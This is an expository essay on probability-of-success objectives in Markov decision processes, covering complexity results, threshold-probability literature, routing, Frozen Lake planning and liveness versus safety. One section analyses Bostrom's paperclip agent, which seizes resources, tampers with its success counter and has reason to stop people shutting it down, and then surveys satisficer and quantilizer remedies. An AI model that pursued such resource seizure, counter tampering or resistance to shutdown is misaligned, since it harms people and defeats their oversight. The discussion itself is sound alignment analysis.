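PP contains the problems of deciding whether a fast program outputs "yes" for at least half of all possible sequences of coin tosses. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time, and EXP contains those it can solve in exponential time. Each class in the sequence NP, PP, PSPACE, EXP includes every problem in the one before it. PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether a series of additions, subtractions and multiplications ends in a positive number, which is difficult because the intermediate numbers can become enormous.

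The result for chains is perhaps the most surprising, since a chain involves no choice of policy. Suppose a factory faces 30 possible repairs, each with its own price and each needed independently with probability one half. The average bill is simply half the sum of the prices, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Finding the chance of staying within the budget is harder, because it requires counting how many of the 2^30 possible combinations of repairs, more than a billion, cost no more than the budget. Haase and Kiefer's proof relies on a counting problem of this type. When costs are large and irregular, it is hard even to evaluate a single policy, let alone find the best one.

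For MDPs without loops, the hardness result holds even for a single budget. Such a process ends after a limited number of steps, so it is a special case of Xu and Mannor's finite problem. Haase and Kiefer's proof starts from a game in which two players take turns to accept or reject numbers. One player tries to make the accepted numbers add up to exactly T, and the other tries to prevent it. Deciding who can win is PSPACE-complete. Replacing the opponent with coin tosses turns the game into an MDP, but under a budget, the remaining player has no reason to aim for exactly T, since any smaller total is also acceptable.

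Haase and Kiefer solve this by linking success to spending. Each time the player incurs a cost of k, the process ends with probability k/M, where M is very large. A player who reaches the last stage always exceeds the budget, so the player can succeed only if the process ends early. The chance of success is then roughly the total spent divided by M, as long as the total stays within the budget. The best policy therefore spends as close to the budget as it can.

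The EXP-completeness result for processes with loops applies to conditions that may combine several bounds, such as a total cost between 50 and 60. Haase and Kiefer leave open whether the problem is easier with a single budget.

Haase and Kiefer also give an example much like Xu and Mannor's. The first step costs 1 or 3 with equal chance, and the budget is 5. The next step costs either 3 for certain, or 1 or 6 with equal chance. The best policy chooses the certain 3 if the first step cost 1 and gambles if it cost 3, which keeps the total within the budget with probability 3/4. They remark that this may seem odd, since a good policy ought simply to prefer low costs. But if policies that ignore the cost so far were always good enough, one could guess such a policy and check it with a PP computation. The problem would then be easier than complexity theorists believe PSPACE-complete problems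 to be.

All these results describe the worst case as the costs gain more digits, so they do not rule out solving problems with small whole-number costs.

### The machine

The machine in Xu and Mannor's experiment has four conditions, numbered from 0 (best) to 3 (worst). In each of 20 steps, the manager may replace it at a cost, which returns it to condition 0. If the manager does nothing, there is no cost, but the condition worsens by one. Depending on the condition, a replacement costs exactly 1, either 1 or 3, or either 1 or 5. Where two costs are possible, the lower one has a 60% chance. Costs are negative rewards, so keeping the total cost at or below 5 means reaching a target of V = −5.

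A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the remaining budget affects the decision. Suppose the manager has two replacements left to make. An early replacement always costs 2. A late one costs 1 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4, or 1.8 on average. To minimise the expected cost, the manager makes both replacements late, regardless of the remaining budget.

| Budget left | Best plan for staying within it | Chance of success | Chance if both are late |
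|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Both early | 1 | 0.84 |
| 3 | One early, one late | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 2 | Both late | 0.36 | 0.36 |

With 4 left in the budget, the manager can pay the certain price twice. With only 2 left, the manager can stay within budget only if both replacements turn out cheap, so waiting does not lower the chance of success. The pattern is the same as in the two-step game, where the decision-maker gambles only after a loss.

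Xu and Mannor computed the policy with the lowest expected cost and five others that maximise the chance of staying within budgets of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 respectively. They simulated each policy 1,000 times and plotted how often its total cost stayed within each possible amount. They conclude from the curves, without giving a table of figures, that each of the five policies has the best chance of meeting its own budget. They report a relative error below 1%, but this cannot hold at every point on the curves, because 1,000 runs estimate a probability of one half with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

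The theory guarantees this outcome because the simulated machine follows the same model that Xu and Mannor used to compute the policies. The simulation mainly confirms that the program works. It provides no evidence about a real factory, where the manager would know the costs and the rate of wear only roughly. Errors in the model might harm a policy tuned to one exact budget more than one that minimises the average cost.

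### Earlier work on threshold probabilities

Operations researchers were working on the probabilistic goal by the early 1990s, usually under the name "threshold probability". Xu and Mannor are therefore mistaken when they write that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied it for MDPs with finitely many steps or with discounted rewards. White (1993), in *Minimising a threshold probability in discounted Markov decision processes*, looked for the policy most likely to earn a total discounted reward above a given level. He derived the Bellman equation for the problem, proved that an optimal stationary policy exists and described two algorithms for finding one. Xia and Pan cite his work as an example of adding the accumulated reward to the state.

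Wu and Lin followed in 1999 with a paper on policies that depend on target values. Toyonaga and Nakao's *Numerical Enclosure for the Optimal Threshold Probability in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2000) builds on both and covers finite and infinite horizons. In their version, the state includes the remaining target. If the target is r, a step gives a reward of y and the discount factor is ρ, the new target is (r − y)/ρ. For instance, with a target of 10, a reward of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, the decision-maker still needs 6. The next reward counts for nine tenths of its value, so the new target is 6/0.9, or about 6.67.

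Xu and Mannor remark that most of their results extend easily to discounted rewards, because the distant future hardly matters. The calculation can still be laborious. Repeated division by the discount factor ρ produces more and more distinct targets, and the curve showing the best chance of success for each target jumps at many of them. Toyonaga and Nakao tried an example with three states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.05, so a reward counted for a twentieth as much with each step of delay. After eight rounds of calculation, the curve for one state had 10,857 jumps. They bounded its error at 0.003 by approximating it from above and below. They report that ten rounds often took around a dozen hours, even with fewer than ten states and actions.

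In *Equivalence classes for optimizing risk models in Markov decision processes*, Ohtsubo and Toyonaga (2004) considered eight variants of the problem, in which the decision-maker maximises or minimises a threshold probability. They showed that the eight fall into two groups of equivalent problems. For example, minimising the chance of ending at or below a level is the same as maximising the chance of ending above it. They also showed that earlier work, including that of White and of Wu and Lin, had dealt with only one group. Yu, Lin and Yan introduced the version with costs in 1998, according to Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham in *Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs*.

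Within AI, McMillen and Veloso (2007), in *Thresholded Rewards*, had already used the same construction for robot football. Their augmented state consists of the original state, the time left and the goal difference, and the only reward comes at the end: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a defeat. In their example, a team picks one of three styles of play at each of 120 steps:

| Style | Chance of scoring | Chance of conceding | Mean change in goal difference |
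|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
| Defensive | 1% | 2% | −0.01 |

A team that maximises its expected goal difference always plays the balanced style, and wins 44.2% of games and loses 44.2%. Under the best policy for the result of the game, the team defends a lead and attacks when behind, and switches more readily as time runs out. It then wins about 50% of games, loses 35% and draws 15%. Attacking has by far the worst average goal difference, but a team that is one goal down with one step left has a 25% chance of a draw if it attacks and only 5% if it plays the balanced style.

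McMillen and Veloso also generated 5,000 random games in which the opponent was more likely to score at every step, whatever the team did. Policies that maximised the mean had an average result of −0.066, while those that took account of score and time averaged +0.197. For long games, McMillen and Veloso proposed shortcuts that keep the augmented MDP small, such as changing the style only every k steps or ignoring the final result until k steps remain.

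Xu and Mannor's complexity results do not depend on the claim to priority, but they too had a precedent. Haase and Kiefer trace an NP-hardness result for a closely related problem to a 2005 paper by Laroussinie and Sproston on the automatic checking of probabilistic systems.

### Learning from practice runs

Xu and Mannor suggested that approximate methods for large MDPs might make their approach practical for bigger problems. Farhi's R2L is one such attempt. It adds the remaining target to the state, gives a reward of 1 for success and then applies a standard learning algorithm. Farhi describes the formulation as new and does not cite White, Wu and Lin, or Xu and Mannor. Its use of modern reinforcement learning on the augmented states is more original.

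The test problem is a grid of roads, where each link has a random travel time with a mean between 1 and 5. The simpler version of R2L uses Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for every action in every state. The state is the driver's location and the time left, and each action is a choice of the next junction. The value is 1 at the destination and 0 anywhere else once the time has run out. After each link, the algorithm moves its estimate for the chosen action slightly towards the best estimate at the next junction with the time remaining.

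On a 5 × 5 grid, the learned policy depends on the time remaining, as it should. At the central junction, the driver goes down if less than about 17 units of time remain and turns right if more remain. Farhi interprets this as a switch, as the available time increases, from a shorter, riskier route to a longer, more reliable one. From the corner opposite the destination, the chance of arriving in time approaches 1 once the driver has about 23 units. Training took 20 million practice trips according to the list of settings, but Farhi writes in the appendix that the probabilities levelled off only after about 40 to 60 million.

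For larger grids, Farhi replaced the table of values with a neural network. Training took 44 minutes (28.8 million steps) on a 10 × 10 grid and about 16.5 hours (800.5 million steps) on a 60 × 60 grid. The computation is therefore feasible on a single workstation, but these figures do not measure how close the resulting policies come to the highest achievable probability.

Both versions also change the objective by multiplying the estimate by a discount factor of 0.99 at each link, which favours routes with few links. A route of 8 links with a 96% chance of success has a value of about 0.886, while a route of 12 links with a 99% chance has a value of about 0.878, so the algorithm ranks the less reliable route higher. Between opposite corners of a 60 × 60 grid, even a route that is certain to succeed would have a value of only about 0.31. The discount is unnecessary because every trip ends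 when the time runs out, and Farhi's equations for the routing problem do not include it.

Farhi illustrates the "price of reliability" with a trip between opposite corners, where increasing the time budget from 80 to 90 units raises the chance of success from 0.36 to 0.84. These figures cannot come from the 5 × 5 grid that the junction numbers belong to, since its largest budget is 30 units and 23 are nearly always enough. Still, in any network, extra time raises the chance of success most where the curve of success against time is steepest.

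Farhi acknowledges that the augmented states increase the computation needed for large problems and that the test networks are simple, and leaves a comparison with existing routing methods to future work. Since 2006, transport researchers have had algorithms for the same problem that compute the probabilities directly from travel-time distributions. Farhi also lists the need to know these distributions as a limitation of R2L. The learning rule requires only observed travel times, so in principle a driver could use it without knowing the distributions. But it needs tens of millions of trips, which only a simulator can provide, and the simulator has to draw its travel times from some distribution.

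## A planner that pays any price for a little more certainty

The gambler, the driver and the factory manager all need a certain total. In many other planning problems, success means reaching a particular state, and some mistakes are permanent. A common test problem is Frozen Lake, in which a robot must cross a grid of slippery ice to reach a target cell. It cannot enter walls, and if it slides into a hole, it stays there. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes a version where a robot that tries to move right succeeds with probability 0.8, and slides up or down with probability 0.1 each.

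A hole is an example of a dead end, a state from which no policy can reach the goal. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, write P*(s) for the highest probability of ever reaching the goal from state s, so a dead end is a state with P*(s) = 0. They call the problem of finding these probabilities MAXPROB. P* is 1 at the goal, and everywhere else

P*(s) = max over actions of the average of P*(s′),

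where s′ is the next state. As in the gambler's game, this is an expected-reward MDP with a reward of 1 for entering the goal. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) uses the same device with the sign reversed. Entering the goal costs −1 and all other steps are free, so the dead ends are the states where the lowest possible total cost is 0. Because success depends only on the state, the planner does not need a running total, and linear programming finds P* in polynomial time, whereas Xu and Mannor's problem with a target total is NP-hard.

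Neither the cost nor the length of a run appears in the equation. Suppose the robot is in a cell with a hole below it, walls above and to the left, and the target to the right, and that it stays where it is when a wall blocks its move. If it tries to go right, it reaches the target with probability 0.8, falls into the hole with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays and tries again. It succeeds with probability 8/9 and needs about 1.1 moves on average. If it pushes up against the wall instead, it slides onto the target with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays in the cell. It never falls, so it is certain to arrive eventually, after ten moves on average. A robot that maximises its goal probability pushes against the wall, and would do so even if the chance of sliding onto the target were one in a billion.

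### Wandering on the ice

Such a planner also has no reason to choose the faster of two policies that are equally likely to reach the target. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues used Storm, a standard program for analysing probabilistic systems, to find a policy with the highest chance of getting a robot to its target on an example grid. The shortest path has 10 moves. Successful runs under Storm's policy took 345 moves on average, because the robot circled in a 6 × 3 area until it happened to slide out. Another policy with the same chance of success took 34 moves on average.

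Even the faster policy does not follow the shortest path. In one cell above a hole, the robot keeps moving up and coming back until it slips to the right, because moving right could send it into the hole. This is the same strategy as pushing against the wall.

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues then generated 100 random grids of 10 × 10 cells and compared Storm's policy on each with the fastest policy that is equally likely to succeed. Storm's took at least twice as long in nine grids out of ten, at least ten times as long in 69% and at least 1,000 times as long in 23%. Five of the grids show the range:

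| Highest chance of success | Moves on the shortest path | Average moves, fastest equally reliable policy | Average moves, Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 9 | 76 | 76 |
| 0.52 | 18 | 300 | 629 |
| 1.00 | 5 | 113 | 9,367 |
| 0.91 | 10 | 11 | 5,880 |
| 0.91 | 5 | 13 | 149,358 |

The averages cover only successful runs. The last two columns differ because Storm makes extra moves that don't make the robot any more likely to arrive. The difference between the second and third columns comes partly from the extra moves needed to make arrival more certain. In the third grid, the target is five moves away, but a robot that must never fall takes 113 moves on average to get there.

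Busatto-Gaston and colleagues propose an algorithm that cuts wasted moves without lowering the chance of success. It first computes P*, the highest achievable chance of success from each state, then deletes the dead ends and every action that would lower that chance. Next, it multiplies the probability of each remaining transition from s to s′ by P*(s′)/P*(s). Suppose an action leads with equal chance to a cell where P* is 1 and to a cell where P* is 0.5, so P* is 0.75 at the start. Out of 100 runs, 50 go through the first cell and all succeed, while 50 go through the second and 25 succeed. Two thirds of the successful runs therefore pass through the first cell, which matches the formula's result of 0.5 × 1/0.75 = 2/3. The new probabilities describe only the successful runs, and the algorithm then minimises the average number of moves under them.

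This last step also stops a robot from wandering forever. On open ice, neighbouring cells may all have the same P*, so the robot can walk back and forth endlessly without any move lowering its chance of success. The gambler who could stake any fraction of a dollar had the same problem. A planner that minimises the number of moves rejects an endless walk because its length is infinite.

Kolobov and colleagues had already published the same reweighting in 2012, for costs in general, though Busatto-Gaston and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, earlier work had not formally covered this combination of objectives.

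### Putting a price on failure

The usual way to account for cost is to minimise the expected cost of reaching the goal, which researchers call the stochastic shortest path problem. This requires at least one policy that is certain to reach the goal. If every policy risks a dead end where costs keep accumulating, every policy has infinite expected cost, so expected cost cannot be used to rank them.

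Kolobov and colleagues suggest charging a fixed penalty D for failure. In their example, a music fan remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A private jet would almost certainly get there in time. A regular airline is far cheaper, but the fan may miss the connection. Missing the concert would cost only the price of the ticket, so it makes sense to take the airline.

Suppose plan A succeeds with probability 0.990 at an expected cost of 10, and plan B succeeds with probability 0.991 at an expected cost of 10,000. A planner that maximises the goal probability picks B, which adds 9,990 to the expected cost of each run and gives one extra success per thousand runs on average. If the planner instead minimises expected cost with a penalty of D per failure, the total is 10 + 0.010 × D for plan A and 10,000 + 0.009 × D for plan B, so it picks B only if D is more than 9.99 million.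 For the robot beside the hole, pushing against the wall is worthwhile if the penalty for a fall is more than 80 moves.

Charging D only at dead ends can make a state from which the planner can still reach the goal look worse than a dead end. Suppose D is 100, and a state has a single action that costs 1.01, reaches the goal with probability 0.01, and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost from that state is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, slightly more than the 100 charged at a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues therefore allow the planner to give up in any state at a cost of D.

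They prove that every problem has a threshold for D above which the planner always chooses a policy with the highest goal probability, and the lowest-cost one if there are several. They know of no principled way to find the threshold in advance, but consider it easy to guess. On 21 benchmark problems, a penalty of 500 was enough, and this method was at least ten times faster than maximising the probability directly. Below the threshold, the planner may choose a policy with a lower goal probability. If D is 4, an action that costs 1 and succeeds half the time has the same expected cost as one that costs 3 and always succeeds, so the planner has no reason to prefer the certain success.

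*GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) proves that no single penalty gives the highest goal probability in every problem. With a penalty of D = 500, for example, the planner prefers plan A, with a total of 15, to plan B, with a total of about 10,005. This is a defect only for someone who puts the highest goal probability above everything else. If a penalty of 500 accurately reflects how bad a failure is, plan A is the right choice.

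For cases where no finite penalty seems high enough, Kolobov and colleagues set the penalty D to infinity. Their example is climbing Mount Everest, where they assume that climbers value their own lives infinitely. But people who did that would not climb Everest at all. Judged by goal probability, a climber who turns back unhurt also does no better than one who dies.

### Probability first, cost second

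When the penalty is infinite, Kolobov and colleagues keep only the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal, then choose the one with the lowest average cost over the runs that succeed. Teichteil-Königsbuch proposed the same rule in the same year in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (2012).

In Teichteil-Königsbuch's example, two policies reach the goal with probability 0.95 and a third with probability 0.05. The third begins with an action that has a cost of −1, which amounts to a payment. Averaged over all runs, the three cost 1.1, 2.1 and −0.9. A planner that minimises expected cost therefore chooses the third policy and fails 95% of the time. The two-stage rule discards it. Over successful runs, the other two policies cost about 1.05 and 2.05, so the first is best. (The paper gives 1.85 for the second, an arithmetic slip that does not affect the ranking.)

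This rule would have prevented Storm's wandering, but it still picks plan B, because it compares costs only between policies with exactly the same goal probability. Freire and Delgado prove that the rule can accept an arbitrarily large extra cost for an arbitrarily small gain in probability. Their example is a traveller who has to cross a river above a waterfall. Walking farther upstream before swimming lowers the risk of being swept over the edge, and after 10,000 metres there is a bridge. Under the two-stage rule, the traveller always walks to the bridge, even though swimming from just before it would be almost as safe.

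Exact ties are also rare when probabilities are estimated from data. If the estimates for plans A and B could each be off by half a percentage point, the planner gives up 9,990 in reward for a difference in probability that may not exist.

Another weakness is that the second stage does not count the cost of failing. Suppose two policies each succeed half the time. One costs 10 when it succeeds and 1,000 when it fails, and the other always costs 20. The two-stage rule selects the first, although its average cost over all runs is 505. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes an alternative called minimum cost given maximum probability, which also counts the cost of a failed run before it reaches a dead end. If the failed runs incur their 1,000 before that point, this criterion selects the second policy. It still ranks plan B above plan A because it maximises the probability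 of success first.

### A bonus for reaching the goal

Freire and Delgado argue that a planner should accept a small increase in the risk of failure in return for a large saving. Their criterion, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantic), gives each run a utility of

U = u(C) + K if it reaches the goal, and u(C) if it does not,

where C is the total cost of the run, u is a decreasing function of cost, and K is a bonus for success. The planner maximises the expected value of U. If u always lies within a fixed range and K is larger than that range, any run that reaches the goal has a higher utility than any run that fails, whatever the two runs cost. This strict priority applies to individual runs, so the planner can still trade probability against cost when it compares policies.

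K also limits that trade. When u ranges from 0 to 1, a policy with goal probability p′ can be better than one with a higher probability p only if p′/p is greater than K/(1 + K). With K = 1, only a policy that succeeds more than half the time can be better than one that is certain to succeed. A planner with K of at least 990 prefers plan B to plan A whatever their costs.

For smaller values of K, the choice depends on u. Freire and Delgado's experiments use u(C) = e^(−0.1C), which is about 0.37 at a cost of 10 and practically zero at 10,000. If plan A costs 10 in every run and plan B costs 10,000, A has an expected utility of 0.37 + 0.990 × K and B has 0.991 × K. The planner then picks A unless K is above about 368.

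To apply the criterion, the planner has to add the accumulated cost to the state, as in Xu and Mannor's method, so the computation is much less simple than for MAXPROB. Someone also has to choose K and u. The limited range of u, which Freire and Delgado need to give goals priority, causes another problem. A function that keeps falling within a fixed range must eventually become almost flat, so GUBS is sensitive to cost at first but becomes nearly insensitive to it as cost accumulates. If u is e^(−0.1C), a planner that has already reached a cost of 100 has only about 0.000045 of utility left to lose. If K = 1, it will accept any further cost, however large, to raise its chance of success by more than about 0.0045 percentage points.

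### Discounts and deadlines

Another common remedy is a discount factor. At 0.95 a step, a policy that succeeds with probability 0.90 after one step scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, while a policy that succeeds with probability 0.99 after twenty steps scores 0.99 × 0.95^20, or about 0.355. As with Farhi's routes, the discount reverses the ranking by probability. The slower policy scores higher only if the factor is above about 0.995. Freire and Delgado prove that a factor close enough to 1 restores the ranking in any given problem, but that no single factor works for every problem.

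A discount factor of 0.95 has the same effect as a 5% chance at each step that something ends the run. If the robot's battery fails at that rate, 0.355 is the slower policy's true chance of success, and the discounted ranking is correct. Otherwise, the planner is allowing for a risk the robot doesn't face. Discounting also penalises only the time taken, so the planner ignores other resources, such as fuel, unless it subtracts a separate penalty for them.

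One could instead require the highest probability of reaching the goal and discount only the costs. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (Savas, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) shows that this problem may have no best policy. In its example, an agent can wait at no cost or move to the target at a cost of 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, moving at once costs 1. An agent that moves with probability 0.01 at each step is also certain to arrive, after 100 steps on average, and its expected discounted cost is about 0.17. Reducing the probability to 0.001 lowers the cost to about 0.02 and raises the average delay to 1,000 steps. More delay always lowers the cost further, but an agent that waits forever never arrives. Savas and colleagues prove that policies with costs arbitrarily close to the infimum always exist, but in this example those policies wait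 a very long time on average.

A deadline or budget stops the planner from accepting any cost for a little more certainty. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) considers policies that maximise the chance of reaching the goal by a short path, where path length can represent total cost. If each plan has a fixed cost and the budget is 5,000, plan A succeeds with probability 0.990 and plan B with probability zero, because B costs more than the budget. Like the factory manager, the planner needs the running total. It still ignores cost within the budget, so with 20,000 to spend it picks B for its higher chance of success.

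### A million paperclips

In Frozen Lake, the robot can see which cell it is in, so it knows when it has arrived. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an artificial agent that can never be certain it has succeeded. Its only goal is to make at least a million paperclips, rather than as many as possible. Even after making a million, the agent cannot rule out that it miscounted, that its memories are false or that it hallucinated the work. As long as some doubt remains, it may be able to raise the probability of success by doing more. Bostrom concludes that it would "quite possibly" always prefer doing more to stopping.

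Katja Grace's notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence 12*, present the argument using an example of just ten paperclips. They list it under "infrastructure profusion", Bostrom's term for an AI diverting most resources to infrastructure for its goal, at humanity's expense.

Suppose the agent has made its million clips and estimates the chance of a shortfall at one in a million. Building a second factory and making another million clips would reduce that chance to one in a billion. For an agent that cares only about the probability of success, this gain of just under a millionth is worth any amount of steel, just as the extra thousandth in plan B was worth 9,990.

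Recounting raises the probability of success less directly, and only if the agent can make up any shortfall it discovers. The recount itself adds no clips, and on average it leaves the agent's confidence unchanged, because the possible good and bad news balance out. If the chance of failure is one in a million, and a recount would detect a shortfall nine times out of ten and lead the agent to make the missing clips, recounting lowers that chance to one in ten million.

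The argument depends on three premises: some doubt always remains, the agent always has an effective way to reduce it, and effort carries no penalty. The first premise does not hold in an ordinary MDP, where the agent observes the state exactly. A designer could try to restore that certainty by defining success as a reading of one million on a counter. The agent might then find it easier to tamper with the counter than to make paperclips.

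The second premise is open to doubt, because drastic measures carry their own risks. If the agent starts seizing resources, people may try to shut it down. A shutdown would not destroy the clips that already exist, so it hardly lowers the probability of reaching a one-off goal. But if the agent has to make a million clips every year, a shutdown would prevent future success. The agent then has a reason to avoid provoking people, but also a reason to make sure they cannot stop it.

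If there is a deadline, the argument applies only until it passes. If the agent has to make a million clips by midnight, nothing it does after midnight can affect the result, so the objective gives it no reason to continue or to stop. Before midnight, it still has an incentive to use every resource it can get.

The third premise is true of any planner that solves MAXPROB, and the most obvious reply to Bostrom is to change it by penalising effort. If a success is worth 10 million units, removing a one-in-a-million chance of failure is worth at most 10 units, and the agent stops when the penalty for every further precaution exceeds the gain. For this to work, the penalty has to cover everything people care about. An agent penalised for using electricity but not land will save electricity and take the land. The penalty also has to keep growing with the damage. Under a bounded function like the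 one in GUBS, an agent that has already done enough damage incurs almost no additional penalty for doing more. Discounting alone does not make the agent stop, since a discounted gain is still greater than the zero it gets from doing nothing.

### Asking for less than the maximum

Another reply is to require only that the probability of success be at least α, say 0.95. An agent that has made a million clips and is 99.9999% sure of it has met this requirement and may stop. But it may also continue, because the requirement does not distinguish between policies that satisfy it. At α = 0.95, Plan A, Plan B and a plan that covers a continent with factories are all acceptable.

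Stuart Armstrong discussed such agents in a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. His satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. In his example, the agent values each paperclip equally and aims for an expected utility of 9, so it is content when it is 90% sure of having made ten. It need not recount them endlessly, whereas an agent that maximises a bounded utility would. However, a threshold on expected utility also allows long shots. A one-in-a-million chance of making nine million clips has an expected utility of 9, so the satisficer would accept that gamble. Requiring a 90% chance of at least ten clips would rule it out.

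Armstrong objects that a satisficer able to rewrite its own program can easily reach its level by turning itself into a maximiser. The word "want" in his title overstates this, because becoming a maximiser is one acceptable plan among many and the threshold gives the agent no reason to prefer it. Whether it does so depends on how it searches for plans and which acceptable one it finds first. The title of Armstrong's March 2015 post, *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*, describes the difficulty more accurately (the post is listed on GreaterWrong's *Satisficer* page).

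A designer can settle the choice by treating the threshold α as a chance constraint and asking for the plan that meets it with the fewest resources. At α = 0.95, the agent picks plan A. The result depends on the threshold, since at α = 0.9905 only plan B qualifies and the agent has to pick it despite the extra resources it uses. Like penalising effort, this method also depends on a complete account of the resources each plan uses.

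Jessica Taylor's proposal, the quantilizer, limits how far the agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. The designer starts with a probability distribution over plans, such as how likely human factory managers would be to choose each one. The agent ranks the plans by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities. If q is 1%, no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was. If one manager in a million would choose a catastrophic plan, the agent chooses it with probability at most one in 10,000.

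This limit holds even if nobody has identified which plans are catastrophic or quantified the damage they would do. But it depends on how safe the original distribution is, and the risk accumulates over repeated choices. After 1,000 independent choices, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be almost 10%. A quantilizer may also fail at a task where ordinary plans rarely succeed. A smaller q would help, but as q approaches zero, the agent becomes a maximiser over the plans in the distribution.

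Jobst Heitzig and co-authors have designed agents that aim for a particular expected total reward, or a range of totals, and do not try to exceed it. At each step, the agent chooses or randomises among actions so that this aspiration remains achievable, then adjusts the aspiration for the next state. If success gives a reward of 1, an aspiration of 0.95 means succeeding 95% of the time. The agent could achieve this by randomising between two plans with success probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90, choosing the first with probability 5/9. Extra certainty would take the agent past its aspiration, so it has no incentive to keep checking endlessly. But an agent that covers a continent with factories 95% of the time and otherwise does nothing can also meet the aspiration. Heitzig and his co-authors use additional safety criteria to choose among the policies that meet it, so the agent's restraint depends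 on how well those criteria capture the harm.

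## A robot that will probably arrive: liveness or safety?

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes across a town. The short route passes through a busy square. The robot reaches the customer's door in 98% of runs, but it strikes a pedestrian in 5%, and usually drives on and arrives anyway. The long route avoids the square. There the robot never strikes anyone, but its battery sometimes runs out, so it arrives in only 95% of runs. These figures are invented, and break down as follows:

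| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives, strikes no one | 94% | 95% |
| Arrives, strikes someone | 4% | 0 |
| Does not arrive, strikes no one | 1% | 5% |
| Does not arrive, strikes someone | 1% | 0 |
| Goal probability | 0.98 | 0.95 |

A planner that maximises the goal probability picks the short route. This gains three deliveries per hundred runs but adds five collisions, which the planner ignores. A customer who is told only that the robot is as likely to arrive as any policy allows may assume that it also drives safely. Arriving is a matter of liveness and driving safely a matter of safety, but the formal definitions of these terms do not separate the two as neatly as this example suggests.

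### Requirements on a single run

Leslie Lamport introduced the terms "liveness" and "safety" in 1977. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave a formal definition of liveness and presented it with one for safety. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the run ends. A property is the set of such sequences that meet some requirement.

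A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. "The robot never strikes anyone" is a safety property, because nothing the robot does after a collision can undo it. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it. "The robot eventually arrives" is a liveness property, because the robot might still arrive however long it has wandered.

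Safety and liveness properties need different proofs. To prove that a robot never hits anyone, an engineer can look for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, such as "no pedestrian is within two metres". To prove that the robot arrives, the engineer needs a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, such as the number of streets left to cross.

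The definition of liveness considers every finite sequence of states, including those that the robot's surroundings make impossible, and lets any state follow any other. "The robot eventually arrives" is therefore a liveness property even though a robot that has driven into a canal will not arrive. The classification depends only on the requirement, not on the robot. If the definition allowed only the continuations that are possible in a given MDP, a dead end such as the canal would mean that the requirement was no longer liveness, because driving into it would show the failure at a finite point. The requirement would not be safety either, because a robot that circles the block forever also fails, but no finite part of its run proves it.

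Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, "the robot arrives, having struck no one on the way" requires that the robot hit no one before it arrives (safety) and that it eventually arrives (liveness). A robot that stays in the depot satisfies only the safety property, while one that hits people on the way but still arrives satisfies only the liveness property. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

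They also prove that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties whenever there are at least two states. Even "the robot never strikes anyone" is the intersection of "the robot never strikes anyone, or from some point on it stays parked forever" and "the robot never strikes anyone, or from some point on it drives forever". Each is a liveness property because any finite beginning of a run can be continued so as to satisfy it. No run can end with the robot both parked forever and driving forever, so a run that satisfies both properties contains no collision. Two liveness properties can therefore together forbid something bad, although neither does so alone.

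### Requirements on a policy

A single failed delivery does not show whether a robot arrives 95% of the time. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) therefore applies the definitions of safety and liveness to the whole tree of possible runs. Once a planner has chosen a policy, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, and its possible runs form a tree rooted at the start state. Each branch carries the probability of one possible next step. A finite beginning is now the tree cut off at some depth, with all the branches and probabilities up to that depth.

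A requirement on the tree is a safety property if every tree that violates it has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a tree that satisfies it. It is a liveness property if every finite tree can be extended to one that satisfies it. Katoen and colleagues classify several requirements about reaching a state b, sometimes through states where a condition a holds.

"Reach b with probability at least 0.5" is a liveness property, because any finite tree can be extended so that every branch reaches b, which makes the probability 1. For example, if b is the customer's door, a robot that has made no progress in its first thousand steps can still meet the requirement. The same argument holds for a threshold of 0.95 or 0.98.

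"Reach b through a-states with probability at most 0.5" is a safety property. If the probability is above 0.5, then some finite set of finite paths has a total probability above 0.5, and later steps cannot lower that total. A limit on the probability of a collision has this form, with a collision as b and no restriction on the states before it. Suppose the limit is 3%, and the square has three crossings where the robot makes its first collision with probabilities of 2%, 2% and 1%. By the second crossing, the collisions in the tree have a total probability of 4%, which exceeds the limit, and no continuation can reduce it.

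"Reach b through a-states with probability at least 0.5" is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. Let b be the door again, and let a mean that the robot has struck no one. A robot that strikes no one but circles the block forever violates this requirement. But wherever we cut its tree, the branches could still lead to the door, so no finite beginning proves the violation, and the requirement is not a safety property. If a robot strikes someone on its first step in 60% of runs, at most 40% of runs can satisfy the condition, whatever happens next, so the requirement is not a liveness property either.

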